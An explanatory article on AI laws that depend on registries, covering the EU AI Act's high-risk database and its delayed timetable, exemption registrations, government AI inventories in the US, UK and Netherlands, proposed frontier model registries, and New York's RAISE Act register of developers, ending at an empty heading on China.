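# AI rules that depend on registries which do not yet exist

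## What a rule needs to look up before it can work

An AI registry is an official list of AI systems, models, companies or chips that a public authority keeps so it can apply rules to them. Similar registers already exist for companies and medicines. Since about 2021, governments have been writing AI laws that depend on such lists, and some of these laws came before the lists they need. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to register certain products in an EU database before selling them. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has postponed the database to mid-to-late 2027.

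### One rule, followed through

The European Commission's *Article 49*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems in the AI Act's list of sensitive areas to register themselves and their systems in the EU database before putting the systems on the market or into service. These areas include hiring and policing, so a firm that has written software to rank job applicants must register both itself and the software before selling it in Europe. The duty does not extend to the safety components of regulated products that the Act also treats as high-risk.

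Someone has to establish who the firm is. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a prototype of the database, a provider (roughly, a developer or seller) must prove its identity before it can enter any product, using documents that differ from one member state to another. The new list therefore depends on older records. New York's version of this step requires more of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state's RAISE Act requires "large frontier developers" to register, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. To decide whether a company belongs on that list, an official needs its accounts and a record of who owns whom.

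The rule also needs to identify the product. Employment is one of the Act's sensitive areas, so the ranking software is probably high-risk. The firm must register it even if it concludes that the system is an exception. The entry has to point to exactly one product, so the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which lists the fields in an entry, includes the trade name and any further "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable. Such a reference is an identifier, a unique and lasting code for one company, model, chip or device that lets people match records about it. Trade names are poor identifiers because vendors rename products, or keep the name and replace the underlying model. The identifier also matters for other organisations' entries. A city council that buys the software must register its own use and supply the web address of the provider's entry, which it can't do if the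 provider never registered.

The firm uploads a declaration of conformity, its own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Technical standards are meant to specify how accurate the system must be and on which test, but they are late. In recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the legislators blame this delay and slow preparations in the member states for a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. The rules for high-risk areas such as employment now start on 2 December 2027, and the European Commission presents the new timetable as a way to have the standards in place first.

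Rules for the most powerful models measure the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, used to train them. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Lawmakers use the total as a rough stand-in for what a model can do, but nobody can determine it from the finished model. The New York law defines a frontier model, meaning a very capable general-purpose AI model, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

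Finally, the rule must specify which event triggers the duty to register, here the first sale or first use. A supervisor who finds an unregistered product needs the date of that event from another source, such as an invoice or a public tender, to tell whether the firm is late or still testing.

At each of these steps, an official consults a reference registry, an authoritative list or measuring standard that determines whom a rule covers, what they must do, or whether they did it. The EU database, the list of sensitive areas, and the missing technical standards are all reference registries. A gap in the list or the standards can stall the rule even if the database works.

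### Registries, licences and disclosure

A registry differs from a licensing scheme, in which an authority examines applicants and may refuse them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of frontier models to which developers would have to report before public deployment, and it deliberately leaves out licensing requirements and mandatory standards. Developers could go ahead once they had filed, so an entry would not signal approval. The state would learn that the model exists and the name of someone answerable for it. McKernon and colleagues point out that company registration already works this way. A corporation has to name an agent who can accept legal papers, because a lawsuit against it could not begin otherwise.

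A disclosure duty requires a company to publish something, usually on its own website. New York imposes both registration and disclosure duties. Large frontier developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports. These reports do not form a registry, because a reader must already know that a developer exists to look for its report. The reports also don't show which other developers failed to publish one.

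The term "model registry" can also cause confusion, because software engineers use it for the internal store where a company keeps successive versions of its own models. Such a store may be thorough, and an inspector might one day ask to see it, but the company controls what goes in and no legal duty depends on it.

### How far a rule reaches

A registry can exist and still do very little. Its effect depends on three things in a row, and a simple product gives the share of cases that a rule reaches through it:

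reach = coverage × share of listed entries that are correct × share of correct entries someone acts on

Coverage is the share of the entries a registry should contain that it actually contains. Each later share is calculated only from the cases that remain after the previous step.

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 AI systems belong on the list and providers have registered 600 of them, so coverage is 0.6. Of the 600 entries, 480 are correct (0.8). Officials act on 240 of those (0.5), where acting may mean only reading the entry and asking the firm a question. The rule's reach is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, or about a quarter of the systems it was meant for, although none of the three shares looks disastrous by itself.

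The shares have to be calculated in that order. If the officials had acted on half of all 600 entries, right or wrong, multiplying by 0.5 could mislead, since they might have spent much of their time on the 120 bad ones. The product can also be used to compare improvements. With these numbers, correcting every entry would raise the reach only to 0.30, while full coverage would raise it to 0.40 and a response to every correct entry would raise it to 0.48. The formula treats all systems alike, so if the 400 missing ones include those most likely to hurt somebody, 0.24 overstates how well the rule works.

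For real AI laws, the third share is mostly unknown. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of legal documents, does not establish whether the authorities named in the laws receive the reports due to them, or whether anything happens when they do. Eleven of the jurisdictions have bodies that evaluate AI, but the survey found almost no legal connection to those bodies' findings. It also found that no single actor has a complete view of reported incidents. Because documents can't show how officials behave, the lack of legal connection is a reason for concern about the third share but can't be used to estimate it.

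### Why a list cannot count what is missing from it

A registry's coverage, meaning the share of existing systems it lists, is hard to determine because the registry doesn't show how many systems exist. A registry with 600 entries could list every system or, if 6,000 exist, only a tenth of them.

Even if everyone complied with the registration rules, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* would miss much of the deployment of AI systems across the EU, because private companies that only use a high-risk system do not have to register that use. A legal duty to register also does not show how many firms fail to do so. The home page of the prototype nevertheless claims that the database gives a "comprehensive view" of AI systems deployed across the EU, on the grounds that providers must register their systems and public administrations must register their use.

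Only a second count, independent of the first, can supply the missing half. An inspector might go through procurement contracts, court filings and complaints from job applicants, and draw up her own list of 200 systems. If 120 of these turn up in the registry, its coverage is probably near 120/200, or 0.6, and 600 entries then suggest about 1,000 systems in all. (These numbers are invented too. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.)

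The method fails if both lists miss the same things. Firms that advertise their products may well be the firms that register them, so an inspector who worked from advertisements would find most of her list in the registry and wrongly conclude that little was missing. She also needs those identifiers, because if a contract and a registry entry use different names for the same product, she will count it as missing even though it is registered.

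### Absent, empty, self-declared, verified

Where no registry exists, firms cannot register, so a duty to register has no practical effect. The EU is close to this situation. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up and maintain a database, but the version now online is a prototype.

Every registry starts empty. Once it opens, officials can no longer blame the lack of a registry, but they still have nothing to look up, and for a time a missing name is not evidence of a violation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026 and that developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, so a developer who has not registered by early December has broken no rule.

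After that the entries arrive. Most are self-declarations, which the regulated party writes and the authority accepts without an outside check. The firm with the hiring software fills in an online form and attaches its own declaration of conformity. Honest firms' entries are useful as they stand, and a dishonest firm has put a false statement on record that a prosecutor can use against it. But the mistakes are unlikely to be random, because the firm writing each entry has the most to gain if it is wrong.

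Verification means checking an entry, or the completeness of the list, against evidence that the declarant does not control. One database can mix checked and unchecked entries. In the EU, providers of certain biometric systems must add a certificate from a notified body, which is an outside organization with official authority to assess products, but the hiring firm does not have to. A fuller example of verification is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a national database of organizations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to McKernon and colleagues, inspectors confirm what those organizations disclose, and the program runs background checks on key people.

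A registry can have well-verified entries and unknown coverage, because an inspector who visits only registered laboratories will not find those that never registered. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. The same limit would apply there. Audits of known developers could greatly increase the share of correct entries, but finding unknown developers would take separate work.

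### The 2024 review of technical assumptions

Researchers noticed early on that AI policymakers were taking their tools for granted. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, read five policy texts: the EU AI Act, a US executive order, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic content. They compared the technical tools that the texts assumed with what existed, under the headings of data, compute, models and output.

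The EU wanted training data to have suitable statistical properties for the people a system would affect, but there was no accepted way to turn fairness into a technical test. Several governments required safety evaluations of models, but for a wide range of risks no evaluation existed, and researchers disagreed about what the existing ones measured. AI-made material was difficult to detect if it carried no watermark. Compute is the case closest to a registry. Both the EU and the US required developers to report their largest models. Reuel and colleagues thought developers could comply but that the requirement would be hard to enforce, because nobody had a method to verify whether a large model was being trained at all.

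They worried about regulators' expertise as well as tools. They cited the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand a piece of flight-control software. The software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped the scrutiny that might have exposed its problems before two crashes. A registry that sorts products by risk can fail in the same way, even when every form is filled in. They also warned that badly designed registration could burden research and favour large companies without making anything safer. The proposal by McKernon and colleagues, published later that year, seems to address the concern about burden by confining the registry mostly to information developers already have, but it does less to address the concern about safety.

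The review argues from examples. It establishes that important demands had outrun the tools of the day, without showing how many had not.

Some of its material is out of date because President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries on six dimensions, finds the most progress in institutions and organization, and less in evaluation, verification and compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists information asymmetries, the gap between what developers know and what outsiders can find out, among the four main kinds of challenge for policymakers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda, lists the verification of chip locations, computing workloads and model properties as unsolved.

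The 2024 verdict on compute now needs a qualification. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. But he also rated 20 possible hardware mechanisms for readiness, and a few are usable today. Cloud companies' billing records already show who rented how many chips and for how long. Software that analyses power draw and network traffic has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, though only among customers who were not trying to hide it. So a cooperative cloud company could detect a large training run on its own machines. This doesn't extend to a run split across several companies, or one inside a developer's own data centre. Counters built into the chips might help there, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four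 years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If the chip firms had started in April 2026, when his paper appeared, enough chips would carry the counters by late 2031 at the earliest.

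## Registers of AI systems in use

The EU's planned database will list hiring tools and border-control software by their purpose, regardless of which model they use. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands keep lists that cover only AI in government, and auditors have already compared some of these lists with what offices actually use.

### Who registers, and what they enter

Annex III of the AI Act lists specific uses of AI in eight sensitive areas. A provider whose product has one of these uses must first decide whether Article 6(3) exempts it. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk because they do only minor work. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or improve work that a person has already finished. It might also flag departures from someone's usual pattern of decisions, or prepare material for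 an assessment that a person will make. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. Software that ranks job applicants would therefore struggle to qualify, while a tool that only converts CVs to a common layout might well be exempt.

No authority approves a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Under Article 6(4), the provider documents its own assessment before selling the system and gives it to a national authority on request. The provider must also register the system, using a shorter form than the one for high-risk systems. The table combines the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 49 with the fields in Annex VIII and the access rules in Article 71.

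| Who registers | Main contents of the entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, data used and operating logic, market status, countries of sale, declaration of conformity, instructions, any outside certificate | Everyone |
| Provider that considers its system exempt | Contact details, trade name, purpose, the exemption relied on, market status | Everyone |
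| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments | Everyone |
| Providers and public users in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | A shortened version of the entries above | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Provider testing a system in real-world conditions | Details of the test | The Commission and market surveillance authorities, unless the provider agrees to publication |
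| Those registering high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Left to national registers | Left to national registers |

The Commission controls the database and must make the public part easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download the whole list and compare it with her own. Providers must keep their entries up to date. *Article 71* requires the Commission to help them file, but nobody has a duty under it to check the entries.

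The rule in the last row of the table has an odd gap. Article 49 sends high-risk infrastructure systems to national registers, but its paragraph on exempt systems, which go into the EU database, makes no exception for infrastructure. On a literal reading, a program that helps run a power grid goes into the EU database only if its maker considers it exempt.

### The closed section

Police and border systems go into a part of the database that the public cannot see. This secrecy makes sense because a public entry could reveal to suspects what a police force can detect. But the entries also contain less information than public ones, and the need for secrecy doesn't explain that, since only officials will read them.

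A provider of a high-risk police system leaves out of its register entry the description of the system's data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. It also leaves out any notified body's certificate, the only item in a provider's entry that someone else produces. A police force that registers its own use of a system leaves out the summaries of its two impact assessments.

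The shortest entries are those for police and border systems that their providers consider exempt. Article 49(4) asks for points 1 to 5, 8 and 9 of the relevant form, and the exemption relied on is point 6. An authority with full access to the closed section would learn that a product exists, who sells it, what it is for and whether it is still on the market. It would not learn why the provider thinks the high-risk rules don't apply. It would have to request the assessment, product by product. (Point 9 no longer exists. The legislators deleted it in July 2026 and left the reference to it in place.)

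### A duty with nowhere to file

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. A day later, Henning (2026) pointed out in the Euractiv article *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the regulation had postponed other high-risk duties but not the separate article on registration. Companies might therefore have to register from 2 August 2026, roughly a year before the database is expected to be ready.

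The duty to register high-risk AI systems under Article 49 of the EU's AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49 is in Section 5 and has no date of its own, so it follows the Act's general date. The European Commission's consolidated version marks no change to Article 49. The law firm Steptoe reads the amending regulation as leaving unchanged the start date of every duty it doesn't mention, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, records that the duty "formally remains applicable".

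Official timelines don't settle when registration starts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, draws its timeline partly from the Commission's. It gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the Act and 2 December 2027 for the rules on high-risk systems in sensitive areas, with no separate date for registration. The legislators' explanation of the delay mentions only Sections 1 to 3 and gives no reason for treating registration differently, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a decision.

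Providers' duty to register under Article 49 of the EU AI Act will probably have almost no effect until December 2027, even if the Commission opens the database sooner. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Providers would also have to attach a declaration of conformity with technical requirements that do not yet apply.

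The Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover apply to breaches of the provider duties listed in Article 16. Registration is one of those duties, but Article 16 is in Section 3, which does not apply until December 2027. Member states can still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a firm could in theory be penalised before then for not registering. A national authority that imposed such a penalty would have to explain how the firm could have complied, and courts do not normally require people to do the impossible.

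The mismatch posed a greater risk to public bodies. Article 26(8) forbids them to use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. If that ban had started in August 2026, a city council could not lawfully have begun using any new high-risk system that must be registered there, because no provider could have registered one. The ban is in Section 3, so the postponement applied to it.

A cautious provider can fill in the fields now, date the file and keep it. It is less clear what the provider should do when the database opens. Article 49 requires registration before a product is first sold or used, but has no rule for products first sold or used when there was nowhere to register. The EU's medical device law handled this better by tying comparable duties to the opening of its database.

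### Systems that providers declare exempt

The European Commission's original proposal of 19 November 2025 went further than the amending regulation. Providers would no longer have had to register systems they considered exempt. The Commission presented this as a lighter burden for AI that does low-risk tasks in high-risk areas. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, said the change would relieve "a vast number of businesses" of a task that was disproportionate because these systems pose no significant risk. Before selling a system, providers would still have had to document why they considered it exempt.

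That argument assumes that the system poses no significant risk, which is what registration is there to test. Only the provider has made that finding, and it saves money by making it. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, objected on this ground in a joint opinion in January. They wrote that the change would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to, because a successful claim would also take them out of public view. *AI Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that 60 civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals sent the legislators a letter opposing the deletion. EDRi considers this registration one of the Act's most important transparency safeguards.

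Dropping it would also have damaged enforcement. Under Article 80 of the Act, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can re-examine a system that its provider has classified as exempt and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The same article directs them to the EU database as a source when they choose what to check. Without the entries, authorities could still have requested a provider's written assessment, but they would have had no way of knowing it existed.

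The Parliament and the member states rejected the deletion. Under their deal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers must register such systems even if they consider them exempt. The final regulation keeps the requirement, describing registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the form.

The legislators removed the provider's short summary of why it considered the system exempt and the list of member states where the system was on sale. The entry still names the exemption claimed, which could be as little as "narrow procedural task". Readers can no longer judge the provider's reasoning from the entry and must rely on an authority to ask for the full assessment. Without the list of countries, an inspector in Lisbon can't filter the database for exempt products sold in Portugal.

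The critics still got their way on the more important issue. An inspector can learn from a thin entry that a product exists and whom to write to, which she can't learn from a file in the provider's office. The saving for business seems small, since a provider has to write the assessment anyway, and summarising it and naming some countries would have taken very little extra work.

### Older products

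Many systems will lawfully stay out of the database. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules apply falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The date when the provider sold the first unit determines whether the system was on the market in time. If the hiring firm sells one licence in November 2027, it can keep selling the same product for years without registering it.

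The same provision further weakens the duty that formally began in August 2026. On the most natural reading, it covers everything sold before 2 December 2027, so a product launched between those dates would need a registry entry only after a significant redesign. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities face a stricter rule and must comply by 2 August 2030.

In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warns that this exemption gives companies a reason to sell early, especially the riskiest systems, which carry the most obligations. His warning may be too pessimistic, because AI products change often and a vendor that replaces the underlying model may soon lose the exemption. But the vendor is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and inspectors have little reason to examine an unregistered product.

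In 2028 the database will cover new and redesigned products much better than it covers the AI in use that year. A job applicant who searches for the software that rejected her and finds nothing won't be able to tell whether the vendor broke the law, first sold the product in 2027, or has a customer that uses it under another name.

### Governments' lists of their own AI

Governments can list their own AI systems more easily because they can order their offices to report them, but the results have still been patchy.

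In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later put the requirement into law. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department does not have to publish its uses. Agencies write their own entries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the inventories in December 2023. Twenty of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, some of which turned out not to be AI. Only five of the 20 had supplied complete information for every entry, and the other 15 had gaps or errors.

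The numbers then rose quickly. The consolidated inventory of December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies. In a July 2025 report, the same auditors found that entries from 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Entries for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. Some of the increase is real growth, since agencies were adopting chatbots, but some probably comes from new instructions on what to report, which the White House budget office issued in 2024. The totals don't separate these causes, so a longer inventory is weak evidence both that agencies use more AI and that they leave less out.

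The United Kingdom launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 as a voluntary form for public bodies to explain tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. In February 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments. The Guardian reported that November that no department had registered a tool since the change, and the technology secretary conceded that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. A batch of records followed within weeks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025 and considered that far too few. Since the requirement had already been in force for most of a year, the publicity seems to have prompted more of the records than the requirement did.

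The clearest measurement of how complete such a register is comes from the Netherlands, which opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. Entries are voluntary, and each organisation writes its own. By the autumn of 2024 the register held several hundred entries, many of them from municipalities. The Netherlands Court of Audit then asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they had. They named 433, of which only 5% were in the register.

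Most registers lack an independent second count like this one, though it is imperfect. The organisations answered for themselves, so the true total may be higher. Many of the 433 were experiments, which a register of tools in use could reasonably leave out. Even if half of them didn't belong there, coverage would have been no more than about 10%. These were also public bodies, answerable to ministers who had asked them to take part, and they had no trade secrets or sales to protect.

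## Registers of frontier models and their developers

A hiring tool and a border-control system may run on the same general-purpose model. A dangerous flaw in that model would affect both, but a register organised by use may not show the connection. A government needs a list of the models themselves, or at least of the companies that train them, to trace such a flaw or to identify who is building the most capable systems.

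### Two proposals for a model registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, made an early case for a registry, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They pointed out that governments knew only what developers chose to disclose, and that even developers could only guess what their competitors were building. They proposed that each country set a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers would describe to the government, in confidence, the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of any model above the threshold, but would not hand over the model or the data.

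They also wanted governments to outlaw the use of unregistered models. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, so officials would not have to find every offender themselves. The ban would also give force to removal from the registry, the minimum penalty they suggested for deceptive filings.

Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those who deserved a closer look. This is only partly convincing, because officials can't look more closely at an unregistered developer unless they know it exists. They might learn of it from a customer, but not if the company uses its model only in-house.

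A year later, McKernon and colleagues, a team that included Hadfield, worked out the idea in detail. In their example, a model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses while running;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model had demonstrably made such work easier.

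The thresholds are meant to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. The first three are proxies for capability, which the tests of the time could not measure well enough. Using several makes it harder for a capable model to avoid registration. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a small model with 10^10 parameters and 10^14 tokens of data would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is a seventeenth of the general compute threshold, but the developer would have to register the model because of the amount of training data.

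An entry would list the developer, the version and how much of the model was open to the public. It would also cover the model's size, compute, data, architecture, hardware, security and intended uses, and the developer's plans for monitoring it after release. Developers would confirm or update this information twice a year. They would have to share the results of any safety tests they had run, but no test would be compulsory. This avoids requiring tests that experts did not yet trust, but it also means that developers that test less would have fewer bad results to report.

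Only approved officials could read the entries. Members of the public could look up a model but learn only whether its developer had registered it. McKernon and colleagues feared that published details would help thieves and saboteurs or encourage developers to race each other. They also warned that heavy reporting could overwhelm developers and officials, and that companies would have reasons not to register, since it takes time and may attract further regulation.

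For covered companies that fail to register, the report again proposes mainly a duty on customers, with fines on developers as a secondary measure. But a customer who can't find a model in the register can't tell whether the developer has broken the law or the model is too small to qualify. The report suggests that developers could give their large clients a contractual guarantee. That would add legal liability, but the customer would still be relying on the developer's word about figures such as compute.

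### When a changed model becomes a new one

A registry of models needs a definition of what counts as one model. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the name covered eight models of very different sizes. By 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues, it covered at least fifty.

Developers and their customers create new versions of a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples, or by distilling it, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Distillation can preserve much of the original model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Developers also replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and keep some versions for internal use that may never get a public name.

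McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers group similar versions into a family, much as the US drug regulator lets a manufacturer register several strengths of one medicine together. A version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's highest level of size, compute, data or a dangerous capability by some margin, such as 20%. For other versions, the developer would report only the name. To discourage developers from putting everything into one family, any future requirement triggered by one member would apply to all of them.

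The 20% margin leaves a loophole if each new version becomes the benchmark for the next. A developer could release four versions in a row, each with 19% more compute than the last, and reach about twice the original compute (1.19^4) without filing another full entry. Measuring the margin from the last version with a full entry would fix this.

Existing laws differ on when a modified model counts as a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls these criteria helpful but only indicative in its memo *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. CADE, a civil society project, reports in *European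 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* that companies find such distinctions difficult to interpret in practice.

New York largely leaves it to developers to decide when a modified model needs a new transparency report. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one might report it. The December 2025 text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Legislators dropped that rule, so a distilled model probably counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

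A registry entry needs more than a model's name to connect a version with incidents and tests. Suppose safety tests of a chatbot are published in March, the developer replaces the underlying model on 2 April, and the chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions on 10 April. The published tests describe the old version. To find out whether anyone tested the new one, an investigator needs a dated record of which version ran under the product's name, and with which safeguards and tools. The investigator also needs a lasting identifier for that version, such as a hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's files. A hash can confirm that two copies are identical, but it can't show that two versions are related, because it changes if anyone alters a single parameter. The entry therefore also has to name the parent model.

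Registers help only if incident and test reports use the same identifier for each model. New York's law does not include the model's name among the four things an incident report must contain.

The table compares four places where developers already file something about their models or soon will.

| Place | What developers file | List open to the public | Does the filing identify a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
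| EU | A notification for each model that meets the compute threshold | Required by law, but publication is unclear | Yes |
| New York | A statement about the company, due by 1 January 2027 | Names of companies that have filed | Not under the statute's own list of fields |
| California | Incident reports and risk summaries, but no registration | None | No registration filing |
| China | An application for each generative AI service offered to the public | Yes | Yes |

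### The EU's list of systemic-risk models

The EU comes closest to a register of frontier models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", or it becomes known that the model will. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

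The Commission can also put a model on the list itself. It can do this even for models below the compute threshold, according to the Bird & Bird law firm's guide *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is listed. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified. It has to learn about the model first, and it has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

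A model used only internally may never appear on the list. The Act applies to a provider once it places a model on the EU market, and a recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. New York goes further by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the state.

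Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish the list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission had done so by early December 2026. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announces a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but mentions no list of models. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) cites the news site heise as reporting that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

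The Commission may well know more about frontier models than it publishes. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. But without a public list, a company that builds on a model can't check whether its supplier has notified the Commission, and researchers can't point out a missing notification.

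Outsiders can estimate compliance when the records are public. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports a count of these summaries made days after enforcement began. If the lab was right about which were missing, 39 of the 59 required summaries, or about two thirds, had been published. The lab could count only models it knew about, so the true share may be lower. It excluded models that were on the market before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

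### New York registers companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A register of developers avoids most of the identity problem because a company changes far less often than its models do. A company also has an address where officials can reach it.

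Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out the contents of the disclosure statement for New York's register. A large frontier developer must give every name under which it does business, its main address, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owner.

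The statute doesn't require the statement to name any models. But it lets the state office that runs the register require other information, so officials could probably require the names of models and versions without new legislation.

The $500 million revenue test leaves a more serious gap. A start-up with enough investment could train a frontier model before it sold anything and would not appear on the list, although it would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The December 2025 text would have covered many such companies because, as Mondaq explains, it defined large developers as those that spent more than $100 million on training compute. Revenue is easier to check in a company's accounts than compute spending, but it is a weaker guide to what the company is building.

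The penalties for not registering look weak. The law's specific fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, although news reports about the portal, such as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), emphasised fines of $1 million to $3 million. A year of daily fines would total $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". The larger fines might also apply, since they cover failure to "transmit" a required document. A drafting error could also cause problems, because the $1,000 fine applies to anyone who develops or operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines.

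Filing also costs money, because large developers share the expense of administering the law. If a developer stays off the register, the others may have to pay more, so they have a reason to report it.

New York is still building its AI oversight staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in late September, seven weeks before the office opened its portal. EconoTimes reports that the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Chip Dispatch reports that when the portal opened, a spokesperson would not say what action the state would take against companies that fail to register.

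### California and Illinois

California imposes similar duties but has no register of developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York rewrote its law to match, and both states now use the same thresholds to define frontier models and large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected to the original New York bill as too broad and not specific enough.

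California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. From 2027 they will be able to consult New York's list. Because the two states' definitions match, they could use it to identify large developers that have filed in New York but published nothing in California, though it would not help them find a company that avoids both states' requirements.

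A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. Chip Dispatch reports that the law adds independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties.

### Why China's lists filled up

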